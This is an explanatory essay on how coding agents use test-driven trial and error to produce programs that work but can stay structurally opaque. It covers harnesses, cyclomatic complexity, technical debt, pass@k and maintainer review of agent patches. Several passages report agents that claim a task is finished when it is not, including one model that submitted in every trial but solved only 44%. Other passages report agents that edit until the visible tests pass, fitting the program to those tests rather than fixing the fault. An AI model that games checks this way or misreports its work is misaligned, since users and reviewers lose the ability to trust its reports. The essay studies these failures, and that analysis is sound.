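# Trial and error in coding agents: why generated software can work while its structure stays opaque

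## Coding agents, tests and the difference between working and being understood

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works on the program until it reports that the task is complete. The resulting programs often work, but that doesn't mean anyone can explain how.

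Coding agents grew out of code completion. GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, suggests the next line or block while a programmer types. The editor selects the surrounding text that the model receives, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, so somebody has at least glanced at the code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with a goal and access to tools. Unlike code completion, an agent can use its tools to search a codebase (all of a project's source files), open the relevant files, run the program and read the error messages. It often delivers the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before anyone merges it. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, cite a count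 of more than 456,000 pull requests from five leading agents in six months.

The model only produces text. The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that does everything else, supplying tools, prompts, memory and the loop. UT Austin's lecture *Coding agent fundamentals* traces a single step. The model writes a request to run the project's tests. The harness checks the request against the user's permissions and passes it to the operating system, which runs the tests. The harness then adds the result, such as "2 failed, 14 passed", to the text that the model receives next, and the model writes another request. The full record of these requests, results and intermediate reasoning is called the agent's trajectory.

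An agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model, so people are often wrong to credit or blame the model alone. The same lecture reports that engineers raised an agent's score on 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness. But adding to a harness doesn't always improve results. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant improvement in the share of bugs repaired.

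### What tests look at

In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison described a cycle in which the agent writes code, runs it, inspects the result and edits again if there are errors, until it reaches a loosely defined "done" state. In practice, tests largely determine what counts as done. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares what it does with what somebody expected, and a set of tests is called a test suite. A good suite catches some regressions, which are cases where a change breaks behaviour that used to work.

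Researchers usually score coding agents with hidden tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives the agent only the code and a real fault report from an open-source Python project, and asks for a repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second, a set of regression tests, passes on the original code and should still pass after the repair.

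These tests check a program's behaviour, meaning what it does. Its structure is how it divides into parts and how those parts depend on one another. Tests sometimes constrain structure too, mostly by accident. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and found that 35.5% had tests so strict that they enforced particular implementation details. In one case the tests rejected any repair that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. A test like that doesn't check whether the design makes sense.

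### One function, written twice

Suppose a shop ships parcels of one to five whole kilos, and needs a function that returns the postage. Here are two versions.

```python
# Version A: a chain of special cases
def postage(kg):
    if kg == 1:
        return 5
    if kg == 2:
        return 7
    if kg == 3:
        return 9
    if kg == 4:
        return 11
    if kg == 5:
        return 13

# Version B: a general rule
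def postage(kg):
    return 3 + 2 * kg
```

The two versions are structured differently, but they return the same price for every parcel the shop accepts. A test suite could check all five weights, and both versions would pass.

The difference matters when somebody has to change or check the function. If the price per kilo rises from 2 to 3, version B needs one new number and version A needs five. If the four-kilo line in version A returned 12, a reader could not tell whether someone had mistyped 11 or the shop had agreed a special price for that weight. In version B, a special price would need its own line, which would stand out.

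Listing each price as a special case would be appropriate if the shop's prices followed no pattern. Version B is better here because it expresses the rule that the prices follow.

Agents do produce code like version A. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 configurations of AI coding systems to extend a small function, `add`, over three steps to handle four types of number. Seventeen wrote a separate copy of the function for each type instead of a single generic definition that covers every type, including types nobody has asked for yet. Both designs passed all the functional tests, but the copies failed a structural check that the agents could not see. Across the whole benchmark, 64 of 483 outcomes (13.3%) behaved correctly but had the wrong structure.

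That percentage comes from a benchmark of 21 small projects, each designed to make a shortcut tempting, so it does not estimate how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work. Four one-line copies of addition are also easy to read, but they damage maintainability, which is how easily people can change code correctly later. Poor structure makes code hard to understand mainly when the codebase is large.

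### Counting branches

*A Complexity Measure* (McCabe, 1976) introduced the best-known measure of how complicated code is, cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. The calculation uses a graph with a point for each stretch of code that runs without a decision and an arrow for each possible move between points. The complexity is the number of arrows, minus the number of points, plus two. Version A has five conditions, five return statements and an exit, which makes eleven points, and fifteen arrows connect them, so its complexity is 15 − 11 + 2 = 6.

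You can calculate the score without drawing the picture, because McCabe proved that it always equals the number of conditions plus one. Version A has five conditions and scores 6, while Version B has none and scores 1, the lowest possible score. A line such as `if kg == 1 and express:` counts as two conditions because it works the same way as one `if` inside another.

A program can have far fewer independent paths than possible routes. McCabe imagined a 50-line program with 25 `if` statements in a row, none of which ends the program early. Each can go either way, so there are 2²⁵ routes, about 33.5 million, and no tester will try more than a small fraction of them. The program's cyclomatic complexity, which is its number of independent paths, is only 26. Combinations of these 26 basic paths generate all the others.

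McCabe advised programmers to split up or rewrite any function with a complexity score above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". His evidence was suggestive at best. Members of one project gave him 24 routines from a large graphics system, chosen because they were troublesome. Several scored between 16 and 64, and the members' ranking by reliability closely tracked his ranking by complexity. Researchers still build on his count. Structural erosion, for example, measures code decay as the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in its most complex functions.

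However, the count misses a good deal. McCabe exempted long lists of independent cases from the limit, and version A is such a list. Misleading names and missing explanations do not change the score. Each of the four copies of `add` scores 1, the same as the generic definition that the researchers preferred. Although a high score is a reason to look harder at a function, a low score does not show that anybody understands it.

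### Three ways for code to be opaque

Opaque code is code whose workings the people responsible for it cannot explain or predict with reasonable effort. Opacity depends partly on who those people are and how much effort they need, so a team that inherits a program may find it opaque even though the previous team understood it. Code can become opaque in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

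Generated code is sometimes opaque simply because nobody has read it. In 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now, a journalist asked seven of them to build a website for Understanding AI's *What I learned trying seven coding agents* and deliberately never looked at the code. Two produced no working site, but others did. Professionals also leave code unread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the practice, describes the developer Peter Steinberger running about a hundred agents on a single codebase without stopping to read what they generated. Such code may be excellent. Version B is opaque to a shop owner who has never opened the file, but five seconds of reading would make it clear. Reading is harder at Steinberger's scale, because a hundred agents can write far more than one person has time to read.

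Sometimes people read the code and still find no organising idea. They can say what each line does but not what the program will do after a change, because nothing ties the lines together. Version A is a small example of this, and a full-scale one would have four hundred cases and a few dozen undocumented exceptions. More reading helps very little. Somebody has to refactor the code, which means reorganising it without changing its behaviour. Tests help greatly with this because they show whether the behaviour has stayed the same.

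Sometimes the code is short and well organised, but nobody recorded the reasons for its choices. Version B charges 3 plus 2 per kilo, and the 3 might be the carrier's tariff, a legal limit or a guess. Reading or refactoring the code won't settle which, because the code never contained the reason. The remedy is to write the reason down at the time of the choice. Otherwise, somebody has to ask whoever made the choice, or make it again. With an agent, there may be nobody to ask. If the model supplied the number, a reason could appear only in the trajectory, and only if there ever was one and somebody kept the file.

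Recent writing on software uses similar terms. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) places technical debt in code, cognitive debt in people, and intent debt in missing or incomplete records of goals and rationale. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) describes cognitive debt as a condition in which no one on a team can confidently explain how a system works or predict the impact of a change. These terms match the three kinds of opacity only loosely, since unread code, shapeless code and unexplained code can each lead to cognitive debt.

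It matters whether a team's problem is messy code or a lack of understanding, because the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of what practitioners write on the subject, records the complaint that engineers blame messy code when the real problem is that nobody understands it. It also records the opposite error, in which people assume that somebody understands the code because it is polished. A team that makes the first mistake could spend a month tidying a program that it only needed to read.

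### An old problem

Software that works but is hard to understand is much older than AI. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing one system into parts, focusing on how flexible and comprehensible the result would be. In *Software Aging*, a 1994 plenary talk, he described how large programs decay. The designer usually starts with a simple concept, and anyone who understands it can find the places that need changing. Then people who never understood the concept make changes, and each change adds an exception. After enough of this "ignorant surgery", the original designers no longer understand the program and the people who changed it never did, so "nobody understands the modified product". Parnas described the code written by programmers of his day as often "clever, efficient, and correct", but complained that they rarely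 designed it for change.

The idea of technical debt comes from the same period. Programmers now use the phrase for the extra work that a change creates later when it meets only the immediate need. Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a financial program. He wrote that new code "may work fine" and satisfy the customer completely, but that too much of it, left unconsolidated, makes a program "unmasterable". He likened shipping such code to going into debt, which speeds up the work if the debt is small and the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest.

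In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham explained that by debt he meant the gap between what the program expressed and what its programmers had since learned about the problem. They repaid it by revising the code to reflect what they had learned. He rejected many readers' interpretation of the metaphor as permission to write bad code now and clean it up later. If a team only adds features and never reorganises the program, he warned, eventually it "simply does not contain any understanding".

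Parnas and Cunningham both assume that someone understood the program at some point. In Parnas's account, the designer had a concept before other people spoiled it. On Cunningham's small team, every member kept at least a general knowledge of the whole source, and rewriting worked because the programmers had learned something worth putting into the code. That assumption can fail with a coding agent, which can write a program from scratch and get it to pass its tests without any person forming a concept of the design. Whatever the model worked out along the way may not be recorded in the code. According to the UT Austin lecture, an agent also cannot recognise its own earlier work from one session to the next. The next person or agent to change the program may have only the code and a few notes to start from.

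This does not show that agents must produce opaque programs, since an agent might write version B, explain the numbers and hand the result to a person who reads it. An explanation has to cover what makes a program work, what makes it understandable, and why a process can produce a working program that is not understandable.

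## How an agent reaches a working program by repeated attempts

A coding agent can test and revise its work dozens of times if necessary, so it rarely has to write a correct program on the first try. This cycle is a large part of why agents can finish long tasks. It also means that a series of local corrections can produce a working program that nobody planned as a whole.

### One repair, step by step

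Suppose the shop with the postage function begins to take parcels of any weight up to five kilos, and charges for every kilo begun. The function still returns `3 + 2 * kg`, so a customer with a 2.5-kilo parcel pays 8 instead of 9. Somebody writes an issue, which is a report of a fault, and gives it to an agent. The run could go like this:

| What the agent does | What the model receives |
|---|---|
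| Reads the issue | "A 2.5 kg parcel costs 8. It should cost 9, like 3 kg." |
| Searches the files for "postage" | Three matches, one of them in `shipping.py` |
| Opens `shipping.py` | The text of the function |
| Reproduces the fault by running `postage(2.5)` | 8.0 |
| Edits the function to use `round(kg)` | Confirmation of the edit |
| Runs `postage(2.5)` again | 7 |
| Edits the function to use `math.ceil(kg)` | Confirmation of the edit |
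| Runs `postage(2.5)` and the whole test suite | 9, and "42 passed" |
| Stops and reports to the user | Nothing further |

The wrong answer of 7 helps the agent more than "failed" alone would. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it turns 2.5 into 2, and the price comes out as 3 + 2 × 2. The agent can trace the error to the rounding, and its next edit rounds up instead.

Real runs follow a similar pattern but are usually less tidy. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) divided runs into diagnosing the fault, reproducing it, planning, editing and verifying. They counted each attempt after a failed verification as a new pass through the same phases.

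### What the model receives, and what it loses

A model's context is the text it receives at each step. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles it. The context starts with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the rules on what the agent may access, and the current folder, followed by the user's request. The harness adds each tool request and its result to the end, then sends everything again, because Codex doesn't rely on the server to store earlier requests. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

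Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, measured in word fragments called tokens. When a conversation approaches the limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items representing what has happened so far, a process called compaction. Part of this list is encrypted, so a person reading the record cannot see everything the model carried forward. But compaction need not disrupt the work. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, at a limit of 128,000 tokens, different ways of managing the context left the shape of runs almost unchanged.

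More is lost when a session ends, because usually only the files carry over, including any notes or tests the agent wrote. In the postage example, the file now contains `math.ceil(kg)`. It doesn't record that the agent tried `round`, why that failed, or that the shop charges part of a kilo as a full kilo. A later agent might put `round` back to tidy the function, and it would notice the mistake only if somebody had kept a test for a 2.5-kilo parcel.

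The model also decides when to stop, and it can decide badly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes Mehta's analysis of 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of them. The figure comes from one author's analysis of a small set of tasks, so it is limited evidence about agents in general, but it does show that a confident final message is not a reliable sign of a repair.

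### Why feedback saves so much work

A simple calculation shows how much an agent gains by keeping the parts that work. Suppose a program needs 20 parts, and each attempt at a part succeeds with probability 0.8. An agent that writes the whole program without testing it needs all 20 to succeed together:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115, or about 1.2%

If the agent started over after every failure, it would need about 87 attempts at the whole program on average (1 / 0.0115 ≈ 87), or more than 1,700 attempts at individual parts.

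Suppose the agent tests each part and rewrites only the ones that fail. A part takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so 20 parts take 25. The gap widens quickly as programs grow. With 40 parts, starting over takes about 7,500 attempts at the whole program, while repairing takes 50 attempts at individual parts.

The 1.2% figure assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently. If a single misreading of the task tends to spoil many parts together, failures are concentrated in the same attempts and more of the other attempts succeed. The figure of 25 assumes that the tests show which part is broken, that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, and that a repair leaves the finished parts unchanged.

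That last condition often fails in real software. Suppose each attempt also has a 40% chance of breaking one finished part. The number of working parts then rises by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 per attempt on average, and the job takes about 50 attempts instead of 25. If the chance of breaking a part reaches 80%, the agent makes no progress on average.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this difficulty in *When Requirements Interact*. They call requirements additive if a programmer can settle each one separately, and interdependent if the choice made for one restricts the choices for another. In their early trials, simply adding more requirements left the tasks easy, because models satisfied them one at a time. Interdependent requirements were harder. In one failed attempt, the agent had to add a signature to a transaction while keeping two copies of the program's state separate.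 It met the first requirement but not the second, because the copies still shared the same transaction and signing one also changed the other.

GPT-6 Astra did best on the benchmark, passing 74% of its attempts, and wrote the least, about 17,200 tokens per attempt. Among the four GPT models tested, the one that wrote the most, at 31,800 tokens, passed 66%. Cai and colleagues attribute the extra length largely to unproductive trial and error. That's plausible, but the comparison didn't examine what the extra text contained.

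More testing can still help when requirements interact. After training on similar tasks, one model went from 3.0 to 4.9 rounds of editing and testing per run, and its pass rate rose from 59% to 71%. The training also led it to think longer and change more files, so the extra rounds may explain only part of the improvement.

### Parallel attempts

Instead of repairing one program, an agent can make several separate attempts at the same task. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

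pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When the 20-part program is written in one go, the probability p that an attempt succeeds is about 0.0115. The chance of at least one success is 64% after 87 attempts, and reaching 95% takes 259 attempts.

The assumption that attempts are independent is again the weak point. In *IDE-Bench*, Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five attempts at each of 80 tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 31% of tasks on one attempt. From that average, the formula predicts 85% over five attempts, but the model reached 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% on one attempt. The formula predicts nearly 100% over five, but the model reached only 88.75%.

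The formula is wrong here because p differs from task to task. A model that always solves seven of eight tasks and never solves the eighth gains nothing from trying again. Some failures in *IDE-Bench* were similarly consistent. On one task, three models passed the same 91.7% of the tests on all five attempts. These models date from 2025, but the same reasoning applies to any model that consistently fails certain tasks.

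Someone also has to choose among parallel attempts. In a benchmark, hidden tests can identify the successful one, but in ordinary work the user or the agent has to recognise it, and faulty programs can pass the available tests.

### Restarts and evolution

An outer loop is a short program that starts the agent again, usually with the same instructions, whenever it stops. The model gets a fresh context each time, so anything it needs from earlier sessions has to be in files, such as the code, a list of remaining jobs or a log of test results. Restarting clears the clutter of failed attempts from the context, but the agent also loses the reasons they failed unless it wrote them down. Anthropic ran sixteen agents in such loops to produce a C compiler.

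An outer loop can also use a score to decide which changes to keep. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for up to five minutes, and keeps the edit only if the result improves. Fortune (2026) reported that Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, left it running overnight, and it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19%. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses an equally simple design, in which a single script calls a language model once per round to improve on the current best program. The script broke ten records for packing circles, at a cost of $28.

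An agent that keeps only its current best program can reach a point where no small change improves it, although a quite different program would do better. Evolutionary loops try to avoid this by keeping a varied collection of programs. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced as a way to discover algorithms. Google has offered it to all its cloud customers since July 2026, according to *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026).

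*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a system in which a person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate program. The system draws programs from its database and prompts a language model to modify them. It then compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database.

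In AlphaEvolve's usual form, the model cannot run a program before proposing it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) runs several agents in parallel and lets each one write and run its own experiments before it submits a program for scoring. The system sorts submissions into cells by features such as complexity, and keeps a program if its cell is empty or if it outscores the program already there. A mediocre program of an unusual kind can therefore remain and give later edits a different starting point.

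Peng and colleagues ran the same system with and without experiments on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop, using three inexpensive models. With every model, the agents that could experiment produced better programs than the agents that couldn't, and better programs than OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They also needed far fewer scored submissions to match the final quality of the other two. This is good evidence that feedback helps, because the two versions differed only in their access to experiments, although each combination had just five runs.

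Even so, evolutionary loops are wasteful. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, each lasting 100 rounds. The lineage from the starting program to the best one was typically only four to six programs long, so most of the effort went into branches that did not lead to the best program. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Edits most often tuned numbers, although changes to a program's architecture were more likely to raise the score.

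They also took 36 high-scoring programs from these runs and gave a model the original prompt for each one ten more times. The new programs almost always ran and almost never matched the original, but they typically earned about three-quarters of its score. So quite different programs can earn similar scores, and chance partly determines which of them the loop keeps.

### Is this really a search?

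"Search" is a fair word for evolutionary loops, which generate many candidates and keep those that score well. It fits a single agent repairing a single fault less well, because only some runs look like the agent is trying changes blindly until one passes. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two agents on django-15863, a fault that made a number-formatting function lose precision and took one line to repair. Both agents used the same harness and took a similar number of actions (37 and 36). The one running Claude 4 Sonnet read the code, reproduced the fault, fixed it with a single edit and checked the result several times. The one running GPT-4, a much older model, found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed to repair the fault.

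Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench. Because the agents shared the same tasks, the researchers could re-examine the common belief that long runs are a sign of failure. Majgaonkar and colleagues had found that failed trajectories were consistently longer than successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found this when they looked at each agent separately, with failures 14% to 112% longer than successes.

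However, hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures, so the difference may come from the tasks. Comparing different agents on the same task reversed the result. The agents that succeeded took 44.0 steps on average, and those that failed took 39.6. But the successful agents may be stronger ones that also happen to take more steps. Either way, you can't tell from the length of a run whether the agent is lost.

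The order of the work was more informative. Agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Spending more of the run on tests and other checks also correlated with success, but more weakly. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with only 0.1% of its steps spent on checks, presumably because its model usually got the repair right without them. These correlations don't prove that reading first causes success, because the newer models tended to read first and were also better at most other things.

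More recent models work in different ways. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 trajectories from 117 models. On a shared set of 110 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 actions and Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6. The gap persists on tasks that both models solve every time. On one such task, Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions, including 25.4 to explore and read the code and 6.6 to run tests, while Sol averaged 11.6, including 4.6 to explore and read and 4.6 to run tests. Part of the difference is that Sol would request 800 lines of a file in one command where Opus 5 made many narrow searches, so fewer actions do not necessarily mean less reading.

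In the same data, Claude Opus 4.8 took 31.3 actions per run at the lowest effort setting and 54.4 at the highest, which lets it think harder. More than half of the increase was exploring and reading, while test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4. The model also reviewed its own changes after the last edit in 67% of runs, up from 13%. This suggests that agents are not guessing blindly, because the extra effort would then probably go mostly into more guesses and tests.

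Planning also seems to matter. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* found that when the planning function was removed from a harness, a small model often stopped early, and the share of its runs that ended without an edit rose from 28% to 69%. Two larger models still made edits but took longer to finish, and one of them needed 108 turns instead of 74.

A model's internal activity also gives some indication of whether its program will pass its tests. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded this activity in two mid-sized models over 22,714 trajectories, which typically had 52 steps but only two edits, and trained simple classifiers to predict the test results from it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored up to 0.83 for the current program. For the program 25 steps later, they scored about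 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on another.

Silva and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models anticipate edits they have not yet made. The evidence is suggestive, but a classifier could do slightly better than chance over long distances just by detecting which tasks are easy. Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not use the information a classifier can extract.

Most runs by strong models are better described as "guided trial and error" than as "search". The model reads enough to form a good guess, then uses test results to correct the guess when it is wrong. Blind retries still occur. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of successful runs involved blind retries, missing checks or disordered work.

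### Small repairs that no agent found

An agent that makes good guesses and tests them can still fail on tasks that look easy. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's collection, all 19 agents failed on the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Twelve of these required changing no more than ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that each of the twelve would take less than an hour, and four of them less than 15 minutes.

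On all twelve tasks, the best-performing agent found the file that needed changing, and on ten it edited that file. In ten of the twelve cases, Mehtiyev and Assunção blame the agent's judgement of the program's architecture. It typically treated the symptom where it appeared instead of the cause, or misjudged how much of the program the repair should cover.

One of these faults was in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a chart's resolution setting and records the original value. But saving a chart stored the doubled value, and loading the chart doubled it again, so the setting went from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent took 61 steps and edited four files that control the display, trying to stop the doubling. The project's own fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving.

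A few of these twelve failures may reflect overly strict tests like those OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench. The agents also date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But where the diagnosis is right, more rounds of the loop would not have helped, because the agents' repairs ran and passed the tests the agents had written for themselves, which left no error message to respond to.

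## What passing tests establish and what they leave open

An agent that misdiagnoses a fault can still write a repair that passes every test it runs. Each test rules out the programs that give a wrong result in one case, and usually a great many possible programs pass them all. Those programs can differ in structure and in how they handle inputs that no test covers, but the test results don't show these differences.

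### Programs that pass the same tests

Suppose the shop's test suite contains only the five whole-kilo parcels. All the programs below pass it. The shop now rounds weights up to a whole kilo when it charges, so parcels of 2.2 and 2.5 kilos should both cost 9, and only the last program gets both right.

| Program | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg | 2.5 kg | 2.2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, the chain of special cases | All correct | No price | No price |
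| `3 + 2 * kg` | All correct | 8 | 7.4 |
| `3 + 2 * round(kg)` | All correct | 7 | 7 |
| `3 + 2 * int(kg + 0.5)` | All correct | 9 | 7 |
| `3 + 2 * math.ceil(kg)` | All correct | 9 | 9 |

A test for a 2.5-kilo parcel rules out the first three programs. The fourth, which rounds to the nearest kilo and halves up, still passes but undercharges the customer with the 2.2-kilo parcel.

Even for this tiny function, an enormous number of possible programs would pass the tests. If the shop's scale shows weights in steps of 100 grams, there are 50 possible weights up to five kilos, and the five tests leave 45 of them unchecked. If each price could be any whole number from 1 to 20, then 20⁴⁵ different price lists (about 3.5 × 10⁵⁸) would pass the tests, but only one of them would match the shop's prices at every weight.

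Tests work much better in practice than that count suggests, because nobody writes programs at random. A programmer whose code gets five prices right has probably understood the rule. So how strong the evidence from a pass is depends on who or what wrote the program, as well as on the tests.

Passing tests for all 50 weights would establish that every price is correct, but not how the code is structured. Both a chain of 50 special cases and the single line with `math.ceil` would pass.

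### How likely a passing program is to be correct

Let p be the share of an agent's attempts that are correct, and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes anyway. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1. The 300 correct programs pass, and so do 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Of the 370 programs that pass, 300 are correct, or 81%. In general:

chance that a passing program is correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

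If a weaker agent, or the same agent on a harder task, gets only 2% of its 1,000 attempts right, 20 correct programs pass along with 98 of the 980 wrong ones. A passing program then has only a 17% chance of being correct, even though the tests are the same.

The formula assumes that every correct program passes, which isn't always true. OpenAI points out that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change. If half the correct programs in the first example failed, 150 correct and 70 wrong programs would pass, so 68% of the passing programs would be correct instead of 81%.

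Making more attempts against the same tests doesn't raise the 17% chance that a passing program is correct. On any single attempt, the chance of a pass is p + (1 − p)f = 0.118, and the chance of a pass by a correct program is 0.02. The ratio between them is the same on every attempt, so it doesn't matter which attempt passes first. Fifty attempts give a 99.8% chance of finding a program that passes, but that program still has a 17% chance of being correct.

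Pass@k therefore differs from what a user gets. In those 50 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one program is correct. But on average about six programs pass and only one of them is correct, and the user cannot tell from the tests which one it is. Better tests that cut f from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the share of passing programs that are correct from 17% to 67%.

When tasks differ in difficulty, a pass after many failures is weaker evidence that a program is correct than a pass on the first try. Suppose each attempt has probability p = 0.3 of being correct on half of an agent's tasks and p = 0.02 on the other half, and an incorrect program passes the tests with probability f = 0.1. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 66% of the time, but one that first passes on the tenth is correct only 25% of the time, because a task with nine failures is probably one of the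 hard ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when some researchers hoped weak models could match strong ones by trying many times. They had models write dozens or hundreds of programs for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests against much larger test suites for the same problems.

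Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited attempts, several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, because the share of their passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's share of correct programs on its first try. The difference came largely from problems whose original tests were poor. The false passes examined by hand included a function that turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

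Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. If using a correct program gains 1 point and using a wrong one loses 4, using passing programs is worthwhile only if more than 80% of them are correct. The first agent above is barely over that threshold, and the second is far below it. In their experiments with the same penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when attempts were free.

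Stroebl and colleagues also prompted models to follow rules on naming, comments, line length and function length. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite broke these rules more often than programs that passed both. A plausible explanation is that a model that is weak at a task does several things badly. They suspected that the same pattern holds for simplicity and modularity, but didn't measure either.

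These models are now very old, and current ones have a much higher p on problems like these. The larger change is that coding agents read the failure and revise the program instead of sampling blindly. This can raise p if the failure points to the mistake, but it can also raise f, since an agent that edits until the visible tests pass may fit the program to those tests. The formula still holds if p and f describe the version the agent finally submits. Later researchers have therefore studied complete patches by agents, including faults other than wrong answers.

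### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A maintainer decides which changes a software project accepts. In a study by the research organisation METR (2026), four maintainers from three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they said whether they would merge it.

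The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. That figure measures how much reviewers differ, and METR used it as the baseline, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. The adjustment assumes that maintainers would reject good agent patches at the same rate as good human patches, about a third.

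Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the tests than they did with the maintainers, and without the adjustment the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejections were about code quality, which the tests did not check, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were about patches that broke something elsewhere or did not fix the reported fault. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises these functional errors in its account of the study. They are false passes in the original sense, because the patches passed the tests but behaved wrongly. The mix of quality and functional problems varied between models, and METR describes the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet as mainly an improvement in code quality.

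METR favored the agents by telling the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asking them to overlook missing new tests, which a real project would often require. But the agents were also at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. METR says that better prompting might solve many of the problems and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figure of one half shouldn't be applied to current agents. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but it acknowledges that the evidence for this is weak. The result was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release.

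The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests far more often, but it covered only problems that a model repeatedly failed, and faulty tests are one cause of repeated failure.

### Working code with the wrong structure

Maintainers' opinions vary, so a check on structure that gives the same answer every time is useful. Needle in the Repo, the benchmark with the four copies of `add`, has one for each of its 21 tasks. An agent passes a task only if its program behaves correctly and satisfies the check.

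Zhu and colleagues report that the 23 configurations passed 36.2% of the time on average, and the best passed 57.1%. The average amounts to about 175 of the 483 outcomes. Another 64 programs worked but had the wrong structure. A user who accepted every working program in this benchmark would therefore have accepted one with the wrong structure about 27% of the time (64 of about 239).

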